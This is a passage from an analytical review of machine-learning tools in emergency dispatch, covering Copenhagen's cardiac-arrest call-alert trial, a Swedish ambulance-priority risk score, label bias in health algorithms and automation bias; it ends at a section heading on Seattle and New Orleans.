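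A written rule also lets people estimate how many additional deaths a moral limit may lead to. Germany's triage law forbids hospitals to stop one patient's intensive care to treat a new patient with better prospects. *Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic* simulated rules that permit this and found that they cut intensive care mortality by up to 18 percentage points. Legislators who know this estimate may still reasonably refuse to let doctors withdraw care on those grounds.

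French researchers made a similar calculation for a protocol written before their patients fell ill. According to *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients*, denying or withdrawing intensive care from the lowest-priority group would have caused 32 avoidable deaths among 225 patients. It would also have freed 1,225 days of intensive care, enough to treat 92 others, of whom 60 would have survived. The estimated net gain is 28 lives compared with no triage, and the paper reports the 32 deaths as well, which the net figure alone would not show.

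This defence is incomplete because none of these researchers measured how well doctors would have chosen without a score. They show that people can find errors in written rules, but their work doesn't show that the rules make fewer errors than doctors. Finding an error also doesn't ensure a good correction. Massachusetts published its rule on 7 April 2020 and revised it on 20 April, after critics warned that counting long-term illnesses would disadvantage minority and disabled patients. The revision replaced a list of diagnoses with doctors' estimates of whether each patient would otherwise live more than one year, and more than five, which are harder to check. Under the revised rule, doctors gave the worst life-expectancy rating to 9 of 44 Black patients and 34 of 224 others, too few patients to tell whether the change had helped.

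## Copenhagen: an AI that listens for cardiac arrest

Copenhagen's ambulance service ran a trial of a machine-learning model that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The trial compared dispatchers' decisions with and without the tool, which the tests of ventilator scores did not do. For 16 months, when the model flagged an eligible call, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

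In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), mainly chest compressions, until a crew arrives. But dispatchers get little practice. Arrests make up about 1% of calls, so each of Copenhagen's 65 or so dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 a year, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), which assessed the system with the trial's lead researcher. The caller is never the patient, and may mistake agonal breathing, the gasping that often follows a collapse, for normal breathing. Although Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, they missed about a quarter of arrests.

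### From a caller's words to an alert

Corti, a Danish company, built the software and trained it on recordings of Copenhagen's calls from 2014. A speech-recognition model transcribes the call. A second model, the classifier, uses the text to estimate the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. It repeats the estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far. When the probability passes a preset threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The software never displays a message that there is no arrest.

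Suppose a man calls because his wife has collapsed. If he confirms that she is unconscious, the estimated probability of cardiac arrest rises. If he adds that her lips are blue, it rises again, and together the two answers can trigger an alert. The classifier has no written rule for either sign. It learned from past calls which words and answers tend to go with an arrest, so a dispatcher can't look up the reason for an alert the way a supervisor can look up an MPDS card. Corti keeps the details of the model private.

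An earlier version also used background sounds, because agonal breathing is a strong sign of arrest. Chairs dragged across the floor and passing buses caused so many false alarms that the designers restricted the model to spoken words. They also favoured sensitivity over specificity, since they thought a missed arrest did much more harm than a false alarm. Clawson reasoned the same way about MPDS. Zicari and colleagues accepted that preference but found no justification for the particular balance the designers chose.

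### The test on recorded calls

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, first ran the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, testing it only on calls it had not been trained on. Of these calls, 918 were for arrests listed in the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry, which covers patients whom bystanders or ambulance crews tried to resuscitate. The model flagged 772 of the arrests (84%), while the dispatchers had recognised 665 (72%). The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the model and 54 for the dispatchers. The model flagged 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed, but failed to flag ten that they had recognised.

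The model's advantage was greater when the caller had to leave the telephone to reach the patient. Of 132 such arrests, the model flagged 120 and dispatchers recognised 93. These results are good, though less impressive than those reported in early publicity. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) had put the model's detection rate at 95%.

Only 21% of the flagged calls were cardiac arrests. Blomberg and colleagues thought this acceptable because the software would not send ambulances by itself. An alert would prompt the dispatcher to ask again about consciousness and breathing, which takes a few seconds. This holds only if dispatchers keep responding to alerts that are usually wrong, which can't be tested with recordings. Blomberg and colleagues called for a randomised trial.

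A similar Swedish model had a smaller advantage. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviews a test of it on 851 arrests. Within the first minute of the call, the model had recognised 36% of the arrests and dispatchers 25%, but by the end of the call the two had done equally well. The model found 52 arrests that dispatchers missed and missed 38 that they found.

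### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which ran from September 2018 to the end of December 2019. The trial used the same model, without retraining. Before it began, the lead researcher presented the system at four one-hour staff meetings, and dispatchers worked with the alerts for a month.

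| Stage | Calls |
|---|---|
| Calls received | 226,130 |
| Processed by the model | 169,049 |
| Flagged as suspected arrest | 5,847 |
| Randomised | 5,242 |
| Confirmed arrests in the final analysis | 654 |

The model did not process a quarter of all calls because the servers were too small and kept going down. Blomberg and colleagues found that the downtime affected arrest calls and other calls equally, so it should not have biased the comparison, and they extended the trial to replace the lost calls.

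The trial randomly assigned 2,581 flagged calls to a group in which dispatchers saw the alert and 2,661 to a group in which the software recorded the alert without showing it. The same dispatchers handled both kinds of call and could not tell whether the model was running unless an alert appeared. They were free to ignore the alerts.

The researchers then excluded 4,588 (87.5%) of the randomised calls, most of which were false alarms. The rest included repeat calls, calls from the police, arrests that an ambulance crew had witnessed, and calls in which someone had already started CPR. Excluding so many cases after randomisation can bias a trial's results if the treatment affects who is excluded. The researchers had set the criteria beforehand, and the remaining groups were similar in age, sex and place of arrest. But without the false alarms, the main analysis covers only calls in which the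 alert was correct.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. They began CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without it, also not a significant difference.

A 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition, calculated from those counts, runs from about −1.6 to 6.8 percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a gain of 10 points, roughly the gap between the model and dispatchers in the 2014 recordings. But dispatchers in the trial recognised 90.5% of arrests without help, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points.

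The trial did not measure survival. The lead researcher told Zicari and colleagues that this would have required several centres or about eight years. The trial was also registered late. Its registry entry, Emergency Medical Services, Capital Region, Denmark's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls* (2019), first appeared four days before the last calls. Late registration lets researchers choose a flattering outcome after seeing the data, but this is less of a worry when the main result is disappointing.

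### Why the figures seem to conflict

Blomberg and colleagues also compared the model with dispatchers across all 169,049 calls that it processed, which included 1,110 confirmed arrests.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests here but more than 90% in both groups of the trial, because the trial covered easier calls. Only flagged calls could be randomised, so the main analysis included only arrests that the model had detected, usually because the caller had described them fairly clearly. Dispatchers recognised 600 of those 654 arrests. By subtraction, they recognised about 260 of the other 456, or 57%. The model had missed some of those 456, so an alert could not have helped with them.

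The low positive predictive value comes mainly from the rarity of cardiac arrest. In 10,000 calls at the trial's rates, about 66 would be arrests. The model would flag 56 of those (85%) and 258 of the other 9,934 calls (2.6%), so only 56 of its 314 alerts (17.8%) would be right. If 1,000 of the 10,000 calls were arrests, the same model would flag 850 arrests and 234 other calls, and 78% of its alerts would be right.

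This model is very accurate compared with other triage rules. Its positive likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.026, or about 33, whereas the American field triage panel accepted criteria with a ratio of 2. Even so, its specificity would have to rise from 97.4% to about 99.4%, with the same sensitivity, for half of its alerts to be right.

### Twenty-eight responses for each arrest

Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had followed every alert, including those that the software did not show. Dispatchers had missed 22 of these arrests with the alert on the screen and 32 without it. They would also have sent a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more people who were not in arrest, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised.

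A service that accepted this trade would treat a missed arrest as at least 28 times as bad as a needless response. By the threshold formula, it would send a full response whenever the chance of an arrest was above 1 / (1 + 28), or about 3.4%. Many people would accept that for a condition that kills within minutes. Quebec's dispatch committee accepted a ratio of about 11 in 2023, mostly for patients in less danger than people in cardiac arrest.

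The ratio looks less favourable if the aim is to save lives. Fewer than one in ten people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, and dispatchers in the trial gave CPR instructions in only 63% of the calls. If, for illustration, recognising an arrest during the call raised the patient's chance of survival from 5% to 10%, the 54 arrests would yield 2.7 additional survivors, with about 560 needless responses for each.

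The burden of needless responses is also uncertain. Blomberg and colleagues put the increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens at 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. A full response in Copenhagen also includes a vehicle staffed by a physician. There are probably far fewer of these vehicles than ambulances, so their workload would rise by more than 2.7%. The model's threshold was also fixed, so it did not adjust to how many crews were free, which a dispatcher can take into account.

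The comparison with dispatchers' own false alarms is less reliable than the table suggests. Of the trial's 4,283 false alerts, 1,519 got some lesser response, so dispatchers must have sent the full response to the other 2,764. Yet dispatchers' positive predictive value of 55.8% implies that they raised fewer than 700 false alarms. The researchers must have counted "recognising" an arrest differently from sending the full response. Judged by full responses sent, which is what matters to the ambulance fleet, dispatchers were more cautious, and closer to the model, than their published specificity implies.

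Instead of obeying or ignoring every alert, a service could require dispatchers to act on the strongest ones and only to ask further questions after the rest. The ratio of 28 is an average over strong and weak alerts, and those that barely passed the threshold presumably had a worse ratio. Choosing the cutoff would require results at several thresholds, and Blomberg and colleagues' results are for only one.

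### Why the alerts changed so little

Dispatchers had little room to improve on the calls with alerts. They would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests on those calls at the other group's rate, and they missed 22. The alerts may have helped them recognise about eight more arrests, or the difference may be due to chance. The dispatchers had also improved since 2014, when they recognised 85% of the arrests that the model flagged. Blomberg and colleagues suggest that alerts on some calls may have taught dispatchers to recognise arrests on others, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

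That doesn't explain why the alerts didn't make dispatchers faster. On average, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised an arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those who didn't see it recognised an arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared. So most dispatchers seem to have carried on with their questions and reached their own conclusion at their usual pace.

They had reason to, because 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts in the group that saw them were false. Zicari and colleagues raise the possibility of alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to frequent false warnings, but these alerts may not have been frequent enough for that. Over 16 months, the 65 dispatchers received an average of about 40 alerts each, or two or three a month, and about seven of the 40 were right. With so few, a dispatcher could hardly learn which kinds of alert to trust. Copenhagen also had no structured way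 for ambulance crews to tell dispatchers what they found, so a dispatcher who wrongly ignored an alert might never find out.

Accounts differ on what dispatchers were supposed to do after an alert. According to Blomberg and colleagues, a dispatcher who heeded an alert was to send an ambulance and a physician at once. Zicari and colleagues, whose team included the same lead researcher, write that dispatchers were to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. The difference matters because a caller who mistakes gasping for breathing may give the same wrong answer again, which would give the dispatcher a reason to dismiss a correct alert.

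The alert gave no reasons. Some of Zicari and colleagues' experts thought this weakened trust, and that dispatchers needed to know how the model works and where it tends to fail. They also wondered whether the alert was too easy to ignore, since dispatchers had helped to design it, and suggested adding a sound. These ideas are plausible, but the trial tested only one design, so it can't show whether an explanation, a louder alert or fewer false alarms would have changed the result.

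*When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) later examined the model's errors. Of the arrests it missed, 31% involved a caller who described a completely different condition, 28% a caller who described normal breathing, and 23% a language barrier. Such calls mislead dispatchers too. Language is a particular weakness of the model, which was trained on Danish speech, while some dispatchers also speak English or German. In 13% of its false alarms, the person's heart had stopped but they were already beyond saving. The researchers did not count these cases as arrests because the purpose was to find people whom CPR might help. The text of a call may not contain enough information to distinguish people who are beyond saving from those whom CPR might help.

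Simpler measures have done at least as well, though the evidence for them is weaker. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe a Danish study in which dispatchers were trained to follow their existing protocol strictly on every call, and recognition rose from 82% to 93%. The study compared results before and after the training, so something else may have contributed. They also describe an American calculation in which asking only about consciousness would have caught every arrest, compared with 90% when dispatchers also asked about breathing, but would have tripled the number of needless responses.

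### When people follow wrong advice

Dispatchers in Copenhagen often disregarded correct advice. Experiments with other clinicians have found the opposite problem, automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

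| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Similar errors happen outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs. Good advice can also help experienced staff. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of scans for collapsed lungs, emergency specialists' performance on subtle cases rose by 42.6 points with AI.

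These results may mean that people rely on a system as much as their experience of it warrants, and keep relying on it that much when it is wrong. The suggestions shown to radiologists were right 38 times out of 50, and Copenhagen's alerts were right less than one time in five. But reading images is very different work from talking to a frightened caller, and no experiment here varied how reliable the dispatchers' alerts were. If this interpretation is correct, a model with fewer false alarms would make dispatchers more likely to act on both the true alerts and the remaining false ones.

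*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides automation bias into errors of commission, such as sending a physician because of a false alert, and errors of omission, such as overlooking an arrest because no alert appeared. It adds that heavy workloads and time pressure make both kinds of error more likely. Dispatchers often work under these conditions. The Copenhagen trial gives little information about either kind of error. Blomberg and colleagues did not report whether dispatchers sent more needless responses when they saw a false alert than when the software hid it, although each group had more than 2,000 false alerts.

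In everyday use, missed arrests may be the greater danger. The model missed 15% of them, and a dispatcher who has come to rely on it might be reassured when no alert appears. During the trial, dispatchers could infer very little from the lack of an alert, because the software hid half of the alerts and was down for a quarter of the calls. Once it runs all the time and shows every alert, the lack of one becomes informative, and a dispatcher might give up on a doubtful call sooner. A trial that randomises only flagged calls can't detect this, so researchers would have to compare whole shifts or call centres with and without the software.

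Zicari and colleagues ask whether dispatchers should be free to ignore alerts. They argue that because the model is more sensitive than dispatchers, letting them overrule it may lead to more deaths, but forcing them to follow it would take away their control over a decision for which they remain responsible. The EU's AI Act has since made human oversight a legal matter as well. On the trial's figures, forcing dispatchers to follow every alert would have found the 54 arrests but also caused the 1,519 needless responses, so whether to do so depends on the same value judgement as where to set the threshold.

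### Use since the trial

Copenhagen began using the system routinely in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's results were published in January 2021. Few comparable trials seem to have followed. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2024 and found only this randomised trial of any method for helping dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a review from May 2026, found that prospective studies of AI in dispatch were uncommon and also named one randomised trial of arrest recognition. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, published that July, included three studies of recognition and emergency response.

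Adoption has moved faster. Corti's software has monitored Seattle's medical calls since December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*). *Survey* (Carey, 2026) reports that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 emergency communications staff. Those staff wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, where a false alarm does not send out a physician.

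## Uppsala and Västmanland: a risk score for choosing who gets the next ambulance

When several patients are waiting and one ambulance comes free, a dispatcher has to decide who gets it. In the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland, researchers built a machine-learning score to help with that choice and tested it in a randomised trial. Unlike Copenhagen's model, which detects a single condition, the Swedish score is used to compare patients with different complaints, so its developers had to decide what makes one person's need greater than another's.

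The two regions have about 499,000 people and 32 ambulances at peak hours. Nurses answer the calls using a rule-based program that, much like MPDS, leads them through questions and recommends a priority. Ambulances use lights and sirens for priority 1 patients but not for priority 2. Dispatchers usually keep an ambulance in reserve for the next priority 1 call, so shortages fall mainly on priority 2 patients. These patients are often elderly and have non-specific symptoms, according to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*. In the trial, their median age was 77, and half waited at least 45 minutes for a dispatcher to assign an ambulance.

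### Three predictions in one score

*A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version of the risk score. The researchers trained it on data from 24,608 adults whom ambulances took to emergency departments in the Uppsala region in 2016 and 2017. The inputs included age, sex, the time of the call, the distance to the nearest emergency department, earlier contacts with the dispatch centre, and the answers to the nurse's questions.

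Three models each estimate the chance of one outcome: admission to hospital, critical care (defined as intensive care or death in hospital), or death within two days. They use gradient boosting, which adds together the results of many small decision trees. A tree raises or lowers the estimate based on a few facts, such as whether the patient is over 75 and whether they are short of breath. The next tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. The sum can capture how facts combine, such as when a fever matters more in an 80-year-old than in a 30-year-old.

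The researchers then rescaled each set of predictions to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and averaged the three. Without rescaling, differences in the chance of admission would far outweigh differences in the chance of death, because hospitals admitted 52% of these patients while only 1.2% died within two days. Spangler and colleagues gave the three outcomes equal weight because nobody knew how much each should count. They also hoped that averaging would reduce the effect of bias in any single outcome, such as one hospital's habits in admitting patients.

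### How the score did on past calls

They tested the score on 13,595 patients from 2018 and compared it with the priorities nurses had assigned and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness. Each figure below is the chance that a patient who had the outcome ranked above one who did not.

| | Admission | Critical care | Death within two days |
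|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' priority | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Score from dispatch data | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| NEWS | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Score including ambulance data | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The dispatch score predicted every outcome better than the nurses' priorities did. NEWS predicted critical care and death better than the dispatch score, but a crew can measure it only after reaching the patient, so a dispatcher can't use it to decide which patient to send the crew to.

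Spangler and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the score alone had set the priorities, with the same number of patients at each level. Their percentages imply that the score would have been better than the nurses at finding patients who would die, with the number of priority 2 patients who died within two days falling from about 40 to about 25. But it would have been worse at finding patients whom crews thought they had to rush to hospital. Crews took 1,671 of the patients to hospital with lights and sirens, and the score would have given about 630 of these a low priority, compared with about 230 under the nurses' priorities. Part of that gap may arise because crews sent out with sirens are readier to use them on the way back.

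Spangler and colleagues attribute this to nurses ranking patients by their need for an ambulance, while the score ranked them by their need for hospital care. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs an ambulance quickly but often needs little hospital care once the crew has treated them. The researchers therefore wanted staff to be able to override the score.

### Changing the weights

Developers set a learned score's values largely by choosing its labels and the weight each one gets. Three invented patients show how much depends on the weights. They are an 84-year-old woman with an infection who can no longer cope at home, a 58-year-old man whose breathing is getting worse, and a 90-year-old man with advanced cancer whose pain has suddenly increased. The first three columns of figures are predictions, in standard deviations above or below the average patient.

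| Patient | Admission | Critical care | Death | Score, equal weights | Score, admission × 4 | Score, death × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 84 | +1.5 | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0.60 | **1.05** | 0.30 |
| Man, 58 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.6 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Man, 90 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +2.1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | **1.40** |

With equal weights, the 58-year-old man scores (0.3 + 1.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.90 and gets the ambulance. If admission counts four times as much as each of the other outcomes, the woman scores (4 × 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.0) / 6 = 1.05 and goes first. If death gets that extra weight instead, the 90-year-old man goes first. The predictions are the same in all three cases, and more data would not show which order is right.

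Spangler and colleagues tried other weights on their own data and found that the main results held. That is reassuring about average accuracy over thousands of patients, but different weights might still change the order of the three people now waiting.

### Why admission is a poor stand-in for urgency

Hospital admission is a weak proxy for the need for a fast ambulance, though it is a convenient label because hospitals record it reliably and it is common enough to learn from. In the Uppsala data, hospitals admitted about half of the patients at every priority level, from 52% of those with suspected cardiac arrest and similar emergencies to 49% of those who could wait longest. Someone with a broken hip will almost certainly be admitted, but waiting an extra half hour is much less dangerous for them than for someone who is struggling to breathe.

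*Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for examining such labels, uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases where people care about things that the available label does not fully reflect. It also lists the known problem of intervention effects, where the care that people received changed the outcome that the model later learns from. For example, a model trained on admissions could rank people with severe asthma as low-risk because crews have always reached them quickly and kept most of them out of hospital.

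Admission also depends on how many beds are free, how cautious the doctors are and whether anyone can look after the patient at home. Spangler and colleagues found that NEWS underestimated how often hospitals admitted older patients. They could not tell whether NEWS missed real risk or doctors overestimated it. In either case, a model trained on admissions would learn the doctors' tendency to admit older patients more often than NEWS predicts.

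Even a perfect measure of how ill patients are would not show how much each would benefit from a faster ambulance. Fast response is critical in cardiac arrest, stroke and trauma, but *Uncovering nonlinear patterns in time-sensitive prehospital breathing emergencies* notes that some studies find little or no link between response time and outcomes. An earlier ambulance may not prolong the life of the 90-year-old man in the table, who has the highest risk of death, but it could relieve his pain sooner. To rank patients by benefit, a model would need two predictions for each patient, one if the ambulance comes now and one if it comes later. The Sacco method uses such pairs, relying on experts' guesses for the second prediction. The Swedish models make only one prediction per outcome, based on whatever care past patients received.

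### When cost stood in for illness

The best-documented case of a misleading proxy label comes from American health insurance. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that hospitals use to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. The program, which did not use race as an input, predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

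The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The program was fair as a predictor of cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to patients' relations with doctors. Because of those lower costs, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation that closed the gap in health, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

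Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
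| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of the three by the usual measures of accuracy, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last. Having doctors make the final decision did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if staff had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the label helped much more. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried one that combined health with cost, the excess of illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

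*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisited the same case and found that leaving out some inputs can make a model trained on a proxy both more accurate and fairer, although the usual instinct in machine learning is to add whatever improves prediction. An input may improve the prediction of cost because it reflects who can get care, and it then worsens the estimate of need.

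Obermeyer and colleagues studied long-term care programmes rather than dispatch, and their data don't show that the Swedish score is biased against any group, but the same mechanism could still affect it. Earlier contacts with the dispatch centre, one of the 2019 inputs, may reflect how readily someone calls for help as well as how ill they are. The Swedish researchers averaged several outcomes, which helps when the outcomes have different biases but not when a group gets less care of every kind.

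### New labels for the trial

By the time the trial began, the developers had changed the labels. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, describe a model that predicts four outcomes:

- abnormal airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness when the crew arrives (weight 4);
- transport to hospital with lights and sirens (weight 2);
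- treatment by the ambulance crew, such as drugs or oxygen (weight 1);
- admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days (weight 1).

Seven-eighths of the weight now falls on what the crew finds and does, and one-eighth on what happens later. This solves much of the allergic reaction problem. The developers also added the nurses' free-text notes, coded as 1,432 common words and word pairs. Their code is open source, so anyone can inspect the labels and weights, which is not possible with Copenhagen's model.

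They set the weights so that the score would behave like NEWS on past data. This gave them a reason for choosing 4:2:1:1, whereas the only justification for the 2019 weights was the lack of a reason to choose others. It also means that much of the judgement about whose need is greatest comes from NEWS, which was designed to detect deteriorating patients regardless of what an ambulance could do for them.

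### How the trial worked

The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024, with Västmanland joining in June 2024. It covered priority 2 adults who were waiting at the same time when an ambulance became available. Dispatchers left out cases where something other than illness should determine who got the ambulance, such as when one patient was much closer, was lying outdoors in the cold, or already had a health worker with them. They also left out calls received more than 30 minutes apart.

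The dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button, and the software randomly assigned the whole group to one arm of the trial. In the intervention arm, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest score, red for higher model confidence and orange for lower. The dispatcher could click for details. In the control arm, the software stored the scores without showing them. In both arms the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance to whichever patient they judged to be in greatest need.

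The main measure was whether the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, calculated from the first vital signs the crew recorded. Ties counted as correct. Dispatchers randomised 1,845 of these choices. The researchers excluded 350, nearly all because the dispatcher ran another comparison of the same patients before sending an ambulance, and another 250 because a patient later declined to take part. That left 1,245 choices involving 2,764 patients.

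### A small gain, measured by NEWS

| | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Choices analysed | 660 | 585 |
| Ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| Ambulance went to the patient with the highest risk score | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |

Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, and without the score the nurses and dispatchers did only 6.8 points better. With it, they gained another 5.8 points, or about one more correct choice in 17. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00, meaning no effect, to 1.63 (*p* = 0.047).

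Unlike dispatchers in Copenhagen, the Swedish dispatchers mostly followed the software. One likely reason is that following it required no extra resources. The Swedish dispatchers had to send the ambulance to somebody anyway, whereas a Copenhagen dispatcher who trusted an alert had to commit a physician and an ambulance. The Swedish dispatchers followed the software equally often whatever the colour of the mark, although the model was right more often when it was confident (78.5% of choices, against 67.4% when it was not).

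The statistical evidence is fragile. Spangler and colleagues planned for 1,500 choices but stopped early because one of them had to include the trial in a doctoral thesis. They filled in missing vital signs with statistical estimates, and they report that changing the random seed for those estimates can change whether the result is significant. Some dispatchers also seem to have tried again when the software hid the score, since 200 of the 350 excluded comparisons had started in the control arm. The patients in the two arms were still similar. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review of 18 studies, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) rated the trial at high risk of bias.

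Spangler and colleagues' reason for judging the model by NEWS is only partly convincing. They say this avoids giving the model an unfair advantage over people who may define need differently, because NEWS was not among the outcomes the model had learned to predict. But they had tuned the model's weights to imitate NEWS. Compared with dispatchers, the model favoured patients with breathing difficulty, infection or fever, and general problems of old age, and the first two tend to raise NEWS directly. A patient with a stroke or severe pain can have nearly normal vital signs. Ward, Lindskou and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning to improve predictive performance of prehospital early warning scores*, add that early-warning scores flag many ambulance patients who turn out not to be in danger.

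The gain was similar on the trial's second measure, the four-outcome composite (69.6% against 63.0%), but this composite is what the model predicts. Neither measure can show whether dispatchers who overruled the score were wrong. The researchers calculate that the share of correct choices would have risen to 72.2% if dispatchers had always followed the score, and they conclude that services need to learn how to build trust in such tools. Some of the refusals may have been mistakes, but others may have been based on something a nurse heard on the call that neither the score nor NEWS includes.

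A monitoring committee watched for harm and found no incidents. Since every patient in the trial had a low priority and the average NEWS was about 3 out of a possible 20, serious harm from a wrong choice would have been rare in either arm. The trial was not designed to detect a difference in deaths. With the score, patients who went first got their ambulance a median of 29 minutes after calling, compared with 32 minutes without it. The researchers had not planned that comparison, however, and the median across all patients was 45 minutes in both arms. They conclude that the score may help staff tell high-risk from low-risk patients, but that triage accuracy is still low and services should test such tools on more urgent patients before relying on them for that group.

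### Predicting emergencies from dispatch notes

Other teams have made more use of the text of the call. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (2026) used 38,523 records of patients in Nanning, China, with symptoms such as chest pain, breathlessness or fainting. The researchers trained a gradient-boosting model on the 300 most common two-character sequences in call-takers' notes, together with age, sex and the time of the call. The model predicted whether the ambulance physician would record a "critical outcome", such as death at the scene or instability that persisted despite treatment.

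They trained on calls from 2021 to 2024 and tested on calls from 2025, which is a harder and more realistic test than holding back a random sample. A model with only age, sex, time and type of complaint scored 0.68 on the same scale as the Swedish score. Adding the notes raised this to 0.81. Of the 1,019 patients the full model ranked highest, 791 (78%) had a critical outcome, compared with 24% of all patients. Some signals were easy to understand, such as "no heartbeat". Another was that someone other than the patient described the symptoms, which makes sense because very ill people often can't talk.

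The model's ranking of patients held up in 2025, but its probabilities were less reliable. Critical outcomes had fallen from 35% of cases in the training years to 24% in 2025, and the developers had weighted the training to make the model more sensitive. On a standard measure of error in probabilities, the model's error was slightly higher (0.188) than that from giving every patient the 2025 average of 24% (0.183). A dispatcher could still use the model to rank callers, but a service would have to recalibrate it before applying a fixed threshold.

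The Nanning study did not compare the model with dispatchers' own decisions, so it does not show whether the model used any information in the notes that the people who wrote them had not already acted on. When one model in Lee and colleagues' review was compared with call-centre specialists, it was right more often (60.8% against 47.6%) and over-triaged fewer patients, but it under-triaged more (8.1% against 6.7%). Whether that is an improvement depends on the relative harm of the two errors.

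Accuracy on old records also doesn't show that anyone will act differently. It was a good guide in Uppsala and Västmanland, where pilot data had suggested a gain of five points and the trial found nearly six. But ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a Dutch emergency department of a machine-learning score that predicted outcomes well, at 0.84, and at least as well as doctors' intuition. Doctors who saw the score changed the treatment plan for one patient out of 644.

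## Seattle and New Orleans: AI on live 911 calls

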